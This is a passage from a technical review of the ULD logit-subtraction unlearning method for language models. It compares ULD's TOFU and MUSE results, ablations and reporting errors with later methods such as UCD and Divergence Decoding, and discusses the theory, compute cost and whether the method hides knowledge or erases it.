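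Judged against the retrained model, ULD's answer fails in the right way, while NPO's reveals a real title. ULD's ROUGE-L scores on the forget set are also close to the retrained model's, at 40.7, 41.2 and 42.6 on the three tasks compared with 37.6, 39.3 and 39.8. NPO+GD drops to about 25 on the two larger tasks. When asked about the birth of Jaime Vasquez, an author the models should remember, ULD gave the correct date, while all three NPO variants replied that no public record existed.

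Inventing answers works less well for real people. In the Newton example, ULD produced the claim that Newton "was never born" after five epochs, and that he "never existed" and was a fictional character after ten. (The second output also contains the garbled word "characterwinvented".) A model retrained without one biography of Newton would still have learned about him from many other texts, so it would not produce these claims. TOFU can't reveal this problem because its fictional authors appear nowhere else. Someone who asks a company to delete their personal data might well prefer a refusal to a confident false statement about them.

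### What the augmented data contributes

Ji and colleagues removed parts of the assistant's training data and repeated the 10% task:

| Training data | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forgotten authors | ROUGE-L, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.52 | 0.62 | 42.4 | 86.4 |
| No paraphrases | $10^{-9}$ | 0.63 | 43.8 | 84.1 |
| No false answers | 0.51 | 0.55 | 12.7 | 72.3 |
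| Neither | $10^{-7}$ | 0.53 | 13.7 | 34.1 |

When the assistant is trained without paraphrases, forget quality collapses, but the generated answers overlap with the true ones about as little as before. This is probably because forget quality is computed from the truth ratio, which uses a paraphrase that an assistant trained only on the original wording fails to suppress. Evaluating only the generated answers would not have revealed this problem.

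Scoring paraphrased answers can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget 1% of the authors. Forget quality rose far above the original model's, but in their examples the model still recited the true answers word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality fell by many orders of magnitude.

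This matters for ULD because its training data, like the test, contrasts a paraphrased true answer with false ones, so training prepares it for this kind of comparison. The sentences differ (GPT-3.5 wrote the training versions and GPT-4 the test versions), so ULD doesn't train on the test itself.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the extra data explains ULD's success by giving it to the baselines, which got worse. The utility of NPO+KL, for instance, fell from 0.32 to 0.08. The data alone therefore doesn't produce good scores. Conventional methods might still benefit from paraphrases without the false answers, which the baselines also received as material to retain. A KL retain term then trains the model to preserve its predictions on false statements about the authors it should forget. Ji's conference slides describe the augmentation as "mostly useful for our method".

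Removing the false answers has the opposite effect from removing the paraphrases. Forget quality hardly changes, but utility drops to 0.55 and ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors falls to 12.7. The retrained model scores 39.8 on the same ROUGE-L measure, so forget quality does not reflect a large difference between the two models' answers.

ULD depends much less on the ordinary retain questions. Removing all of them barely changed utility (0.61) but lowered forget quality to 0.22. Keeping 25%, 50% and 75% of them gave forget quality of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.39. The dip at 75% suggests that differences of this size are partly due to chance.

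At a reviewer's suggestion, Ji and colleagues also tried training the target model itself, without an assistant, toward a uniform distribution on the forget set, which avoids an unbounded loss. With a cross-entropy retain loss, this kept utility at 0.56, but forget quality was $3\times10^{-21}$, lower than before any unlearning. Uniform predictions make right and wrong answers about equally likely, unlike the retrained model's predictions.

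A milder version keeps the target's original distribution and raises the logits of all tokens except the correct one. It reached a forget quality of only $2\times10^{-4}$, but its utility was 0.58 and its ROUGE-L on retained authors was 78.4. This ROUGE-L score is nearly twice that of NPO+GD and not far below ULD's. This version is therefore ULD's closest competitor on retention, but its results appear only in the appendix.

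### Training curves and training time

ULD was also more stable during training. On the 10% task, the loss on the forget set quickly diverged under gradient ascent with KL divergence, but rose steadily and stayed bounded under ULD. On questions the model should still answer but that were not in the retain set, the loss rose under NPO+KL and stayed level under ULD. ULD's forget quality improved over the epochs while its utility stayed constant, whereas gradient ascent and DPO with KL divergence ended with a utility near zero. This stability may be ULD's most useful practical property, since it matters less exactly when training stops.

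An epoch of ULD took less than a third of the time that NPO needed on the same two A100 GPUs. Offset ran out of memory on two GPUs and needed four. Most of ULD's speedup comes from the smaller model and the adapters. Some comes from training without DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, software the baselines used to split the model across GPUs, which then have to exchange data constantly. ULD was small enough not to need it. But ULD's training sets on TOFU are three times as large, so the speedup per example is probably greater than threefold.

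Using adapters for the baselines too made them much faster but lowered their forget quality, and ULD was still faster. The comparison leaves out the time needed to generate the augmented data and to run the assistant whenever ULD is in use.

### How far to trust the numbers

For every method, Ji and colleagues reported the epoch with the highest forget quality. Picking the best of ten noisy p-values inflates all the scores, and it requires a retrained model, which a real developer lacks. This selection rule probably also exaggerates the baselines' loss of utility. Plain NPO reached a forget quality of 0.68 on the 5% task with a utility of 0.19, but an earlier epoch might have kept much more utility with a slightly lower forget quality that still passed the 0.05 threshold. ULD's utility is nearly constant across epochs, so the rule hardly affects it.

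Ji and colleagues report no error bars because, they say, repeated runs would take too much computation. They note that their NPO scores on the 1% task are lower than those NPO's creators published, and they attribute the gap to random seeds. Results for gradient ascent on the same task differ even more between research groups. Maini and colleagues never got it above 0.01 with Llama-2-7B in five epochs, while Ji and colleagues report 0.40. *UCD* (2025), which presents a later method of combining logits, reports averages over three seeds.

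The baselines might also have done better with more tuning. They all used a retain weight of 1, although Zhang and colleagues had found NPO scored best on the 10% task with a weight of 2. These limitations are unlikely to account for a gap as wide as 85.9 to 41.1 on the retained authors, but they could easily change the order of methods whose forget quality differs by 0.1 or 0.2.

The paper also contains reporting errors. In the June 2024 preprint, ULD's forget quality on the 10% task is 0.48 in the main results and 0.52 in the ablations. The conference version has 0.52 in both places but still gives 0.48 in the appendix. The ROUGE-L scores in the main results did not change when the forget quality was corrected, so ULD's row there seems to combine two runs. The difference between 0.48 and 0.52 is trivial, equivalent to less than one question in 400.

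A more serious error is in an appendix table that should give the full ablation results. Its three rows for ULD with incomplete data contain the same numbers as the rows for the three Offset methods. For example, ULD without false answers has a forget quality of $4\times10^{-5}$ in this table but 0.51 in the main text. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, since only the main text's numbers agree with the surrounding discussion.

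The baselines' results with augmented data also differ between the two tables, and copying doesn't explain why. NPO+KL has a utility of 0.08 in the main text and 0.21 in the appendix. For gradient ascent with KL divergence, the extra data lowers utility from 0.05 to 0 in one table and raises it to 0.09 in the other. The baselines do far worse than ULD in both tables, but it is uncertain how much the extra data harms them.

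## How ULD compares with later methods, and where it can be used

All the results described so far come from the team that designed ULD. Other researchers have since built methods that use the same subtraction, usually with a second small model, and two groups have published scores for ULD itself.

### Four versions of one correction

ULD, Offset and two later methods all leave the target's weights alone and correct its logits $l$ during generation:

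| Method | Corrected logits | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| ULD | $l - \alpha\, l_a$ | one assistant that remembers the forget set and is flat elsewhere |
| Offset | $l + \alpha\,(l_{\text{after}} - l_{\text{before}})$ | one small model, after and before unlearning training |
| UCD | $l - \alpha\,(l_{\text{forget}} - l_{\text{clean}})$ | one small model trained on the forget set, one on the retain set |
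| Divergence Decoding | $l + \alpha\,(l_{\text{clean}} - l_{\text{forget}})$ | one small model that has seen the forget set, one that has not |

UCD is short for Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use the same formula with the terms reordered, and add a second version based on ranks. (UCD's formula uses log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant shared by all tokens.)

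Offset still needs an unlearning objective such as gradient ascent, which makes training unstable. UCD and Divergence Decoding use ordinary training to teach each small model to predict its own data.

The two-model formula turns into ULD when the clean model is flat. If it gives every token the same logit $c$, then

$$l + \alpha\,(c - l_{\text{forget}}) = l - \alpha\, l_{\text{forget}} + \alpha c$$

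The last term is the same for every token, so it has no effect.

The two-model formula is meant to reproduce the retrained model's logits. It would do so exactly, with $\alpha = 1$, if the forget-trained model were the target itself and the clean model were the retrained model. *UCD* extends this to small models. If the gap between their logits is always $m$ times the gap between those of the two large models, $\alpha = 1/m$ recovers the retrained model. ULD could recover it too, but only if the assistant's predictions stayed flat on every word that the retrained model predicts as well as the target does, even in the middle of a forgotten sentence, and the assistant is not trained to do this.

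### What a second model cancels

An assistant that has learned a sentence to be forgotten has also learned its grammar. The example uses the TOFU answer "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", with invented logits and $\alpha = 0.75$. The first two rows show candidates for the word after "literary", and the last two show candidates for the word after "is".

| Candidate | Target | Forget-trained | Clean | ULD | Two models |
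|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genre | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| style | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Historical | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Romance | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.75 |

Both methods push "Historical" below "Romance", as they should. But ULD also pushes "genre" below "style". The two-model formula keeps "genre" above "style" because both small models predict "genre".

ULD's false answers don't fix this. They share the word "genre" with the true answer, so the assistant model still assigns "genre" enough probability for the subtraction to suppress it, as in the earlier estimate for "Historical". The token filter probably prevents this for many such words, but not all. ULD's Harry Potter continuation lost an "as" that a clean model would presumably have preserved.

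A clean model also provides a replacement answer. In the UCD experiments, when asked for the name of an invented author born in Baku, the original model answered Elvin Mammadov, while the retrained model and UCD both answered Leyla Qasimova. ULD can only remove an answer, which leaves the target model's next most likely answer.

The drawback is that this requires a clean model. *UCD* leaves out the Harry Potter part of MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and novels, because a clean version of Llama 2 for that task would have to be pretrained from scratch. ULD needs no clean model, and its assistant always has the same vocabulary as the target. Merchant and Levy found a way to combine models with different vocabularies, but when they used small models from other families, their aggregate score on TOFU fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.59.

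As a fallback, UCD can use a conventionally unlearned model as the clean one. On the MUSE news articles, doing this with a model trained using NPO plus a retain loss gave a retained-knowledge score of 28.1, below the 34.3 of the NPO model alone. A variant that only lowers logits did better, at 39.3.

### How well two models work

The main UCD experiments used Llama-2-13B as the target and two fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B. On the news articles, UCD came close to the retrained model, scoring 20.5 against 21.0 for verbatim memorization and 43.9 against 46.2 for knowledge of the retained articles. These results required $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a test for traces of the forgotten articles gave nearly the same result as at $\alpha = 0.01$, where there is almost no correction.

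The TOFU results are harder to interpret. UCD passed the forget-quality threshold on the 5% task and had higher model utility than the retrained model. The paper attributes the higher utility to contrastive decoding improving the text, but I'm wary of that explanation.

The model listed as the baseline, apparently the retrained one, had a ROUGE-L of only 0.44 on the authors it was supposed to know, while the retrained model in Ji and colleagues' experiments reached 0.98. A retrained model that has barely learned its data is easy to beat, and the same doubt applies to the largest run, with Llama-2-70B, where utility rose from about 0.45 after retraining to 0.62 with UCD.

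Merchant and Levy used better-trained models. Their target was Llama-3.1-8B, and their small models were two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one fine-tuned on all of TOFU's authors and the other on the 90% to be retained. They did not train the first on the forget set alone because the retain set is nine times larger, so the difference between the two models would have reflected the amount of training as well as the missing authors.

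The rank version takes the $k$ tokens that the forget-trained model favors most over the clean one and rules them out. For the distilled version, Merchant and Levy fine-tuned the target to imitate the linear version's output on the forget set, which puts the correction into a single model's weights. The aggregate in this table is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, and the target's utility is set to 1:

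| Model | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
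| ULD | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Offset | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The rank version has the highest aggregate, but it beats the retrained model only by suppressing more than retraining would. If the retrained model is the standard, the linear version is better because it comes within 0.03 of that model on every score. The linear version is also fairly insensitive to $\alpha$, with an aggregate between 0.74 and 0.78 for every value tested from 1.3 to 4. Increasing the size of the small models hardly helps on TOFU, where the best linear score with 3-billion-parameter models is 0.79. On MUSE, the method's lead is much smaller, and it is less effective at preventing verbatim copying than at suppressing knowledge.

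### Independent tests of ULD

*UCD* neither tests nor cites ULD. Merchant and Levy tested it and got a far worse result than Ji and colleagues did. In their test, ULD lost more than half of the target's utility, and its privacy score was almost the same as that of a model with no unlearning.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to ULD itself. Merchant and Levy report only one of its settings, a learning rate of 0.002, which is twice the rate Ji and colleagues used on TOFU. They do not report the subtraction weight, the size of the assistant or whether it was trained on paraphrases and false answers. Leaving out that data would not by itself explain the loss of utility, because ULD without either kind still kept 0.53 out of 0.62 in the original ablation. The scoring may explain part of it. OpenUnlearning, the software framework Merchant and Levy used, also penalizes incoherent answers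 to the forget questions, and ULD suppresses ordinary grammar in those answers.

The other test is kinder. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, present a method that finds and dampens neurons linked to unsupported statements, and they list ULD among the baselines on TOFU:

| Task | Utility, ULD | Utility, NPO+GD | Forget efficacy, ULD | Forget efficacy, NPO+GD |
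|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

ULD's average of forget efficacy and utility (0.69, 0.63 and 0.69) is higher than NPO+GD's on all three tasks but lower than the new method's (0.79, 0.72 and 0.77). Forget efficacy is not the same as TOFU's forget quality, and a method can score high on it by ruining the model. Gradient ascent with a KL term gets 0.93 on the 5% task with a utility of zero. Utility is more informative, and ULD's large advantage in utility, the main finding of the original paper, has almost disappeared in these results.

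It is again unclear how ULD was implemented. The appendix describes it in one line as logit subtraction with an assistant trained on the reversed objective. The baselines also had matching training steps, batch sizes and learning-rate scales, according to the appendix. Matching the learning rates could put ULD at a disadvantage, because its adapters use a rate of 0.001, while Merchant and Levy searched no higher than 0.00001 for methods that fine-tune the whole model. The paper reuses published numbers where they exist, so some of these results may not come from new runs.

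Neither test is a faithful replication, but they suggest that ULD's near-perfect retention depends on details of the original setup, and that a developer should not expect it from a quick reimplementation.

### What the theory guarantees

Dine and Furon derive their guarantee, that such a correction does no harm on average, from an exact formula. Let $D(\alpha)$ be the average KL divergence between the ideal retrained distribution and the corrected model, so that $D(0)$ belongs to the uncorrected target. Let $K_{\text{clean}}$ and $K_{\text{forget}}$ be the same divergence for the two small models. Then

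$$D(\alpha) = D(0) + Z(\alpha) + \alpha\,(K_{\text{clean}} - K_{\text{forget}})$$

$Z(\alpha)$ comes from rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. It is zero at $\alpha = 0$. If the forget-trained model predicts the target's output better than the clean model does, $Z(\alpha)$ falls below zero and then rises again as $\alpha$ increases. The limit on $\alpha$ is the point where $Z(\alpha)$ returns to zero, which a simple line search can find. The other condition is that the clean model is at least as close to the retrained distribution as the forget-trained model, which keeps the last term from being positive.

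In ULD, the clean model is uniform, so this last condition requires the assistant to do no better than chance at predicting what the retrained model would write. Its average cross-entropy on that text must be at least $\log V$, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000.

On retained text, a perfectly flat assistant scores exactly 10.4, which equals the threshold, so the result depends on the forget text. Suppose the assistant gives 90% probability to each word in a forgotten sentence and spreads the rest evenly. At a word carrying a fact, to which the retrained model gives 5%, the assistant's cross-entropy is about 12.0, or 1.7 above the threshold. At an ordinary word, to which the retrained model also gives 90%, it is about 1.4, or 9 below. One ordinary word therefore outweighs five fact-carrying words, and most sentences have more ordinary words than facts.

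So ULD probably does not meet the condition on the text it is meant to forget, and we can't assume the theorem's guarantee holds for it. This doesn't prove that ULD moves the target away from the retrained model, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and $Z(\alpha)$ may be negative enough to compensate. The theorem also leaves out the token filter.

Dine and Furon propose a test on held-out retained data that makes part of the condition easy to check. For ULD, the test is whether the assistant's average loss on that data is at least $\log V$. It needs no retrained model, and it would directly show how flat the assistant's predictions are on unseen text, which is still an open question.

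A second bound in the same paper favors two-model methods. It depends on the difference between the two small models' errors, so errors of similar size cancel. Dine and Furon advise modelling both distributions in the same way, but ULD instead pairs a trained network with a uniform distribution.

Their experiments are all on image classifiers, where the condition failed in a substantial number of runs with poor small models. When it held, the gains were large. One task was to make a classifier of animals and vehicles forget airplanes. The best correction cut the divergence from the retrained model on the forgotten images from 5.0 to 0.48, while the best conventional method reached 2.7. The guarantee is an average over inputs, so it doesn't protect any particular person's data.

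### The cost of every token

ULD runs eight extra layers and a second output head beside the target's 32 layers. Counting the parameters that take part in each multiplication, that is about 27% more computation per token. For two small models of $n$ parameters beside a target of $N$, the increase is roughly $2n/N$:

| Setup | Extra computation per token |
|---|---|
| ULD beside Llama-2-7B | 27% |
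| Divergence Decoding, two 1B models beside 8B | 25% |
| UCD, two 7B models beside 13B | 108% |
| UCD, two 13B models beside 70B | 37% |

Adding a second assistant model therefore doesn't necessarily take more compute to run, since two very small assistants can need less than one medium-sized one. For Llama-2-70B, UCD's small models could be trained on two modest L40S cards, while gradient ascent needed eight H200s and NPO ran out of memory on the same machine. But generating text with UCD took four H200s instead of one.

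Ji and colleagues respond to the objection about extra computation by noting that the assistant and the target can run in parallel. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Consistent with this, Merchant and Levy measured little delay when the small models ran on separate processors. Generation usually took less than 0.1% longer, and up to about 0.5% longer for smaller targets with very large vocabularies. Most of that delay comes from passing the logits between processors.

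### Hiding knowledge and erasing it

ULD does not change the target model's weights, so anyone who has them still has access to the knowledge ULD was meant to remove. How much this matters depends on who has the weights.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can apply ULD's subtraction to every response, so users see only the corrected output. This suits complaints about output, such as a chatbot reproducing newspaper articles, but doesn't address a publisher's objection to the training itself. A developer who publishes the weights can't ensure that the correction is used, because it is a separate step that recipients can skip. Customers of a closed model can't apply ULD themselves, since building the assistant requires the target model's first eight layers.

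Deletion requests are harder to satisfy with ULD, even for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company still stores the original model and now also stores an assistant trained to remember the material it was asked to delete. *UCD* warns in its ethics statement against presenting this kind of method as permanent data deletion.

Some uses need a model that predicts as if it had never learned the information, rather than one that suppresses it. Merchant and Levy give the example of testing a trading strategy on the years before the 2008 financial crisis, using a model that should not know what came next. If forecasters at the time saw a 20% chance of recession, an overcorrected model would give a lower figure, and the test would be misleading. ULD is risky here because it tends to push remembered answers down without a clean model as a reference.

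Distillation moves from hiding knowledge towards erasing it, because it produces a single set of changed weights. It also removes the extra compute needed to run the small models during use. Merchant and Levy's formula implies that distilling takes less total compute than steering after about 130 million tokens of use, assuming an 8-billion-parameter target, two 1-billion-parameter small models, a forget set of one million tokens and ten epochs of training.

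The distilled model matched the retrained model in a test that samples many answers to each question and checks them for leaks. The training signal was also strongest in the middle layers, where earlier research often locates factual knowledge, rather than in the last few. These results are encouraging, but they are still evidence about behavior and do not rule out the kind of recovery through fine-tuning that Ren and colleagues describe.

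The procedure doesn't require two small models, so ULD's output could also serve as the teacher. The student would then copy ULD's mistakes along with its forgetting, including any suppression of ordinary wording caused by the subtraction.
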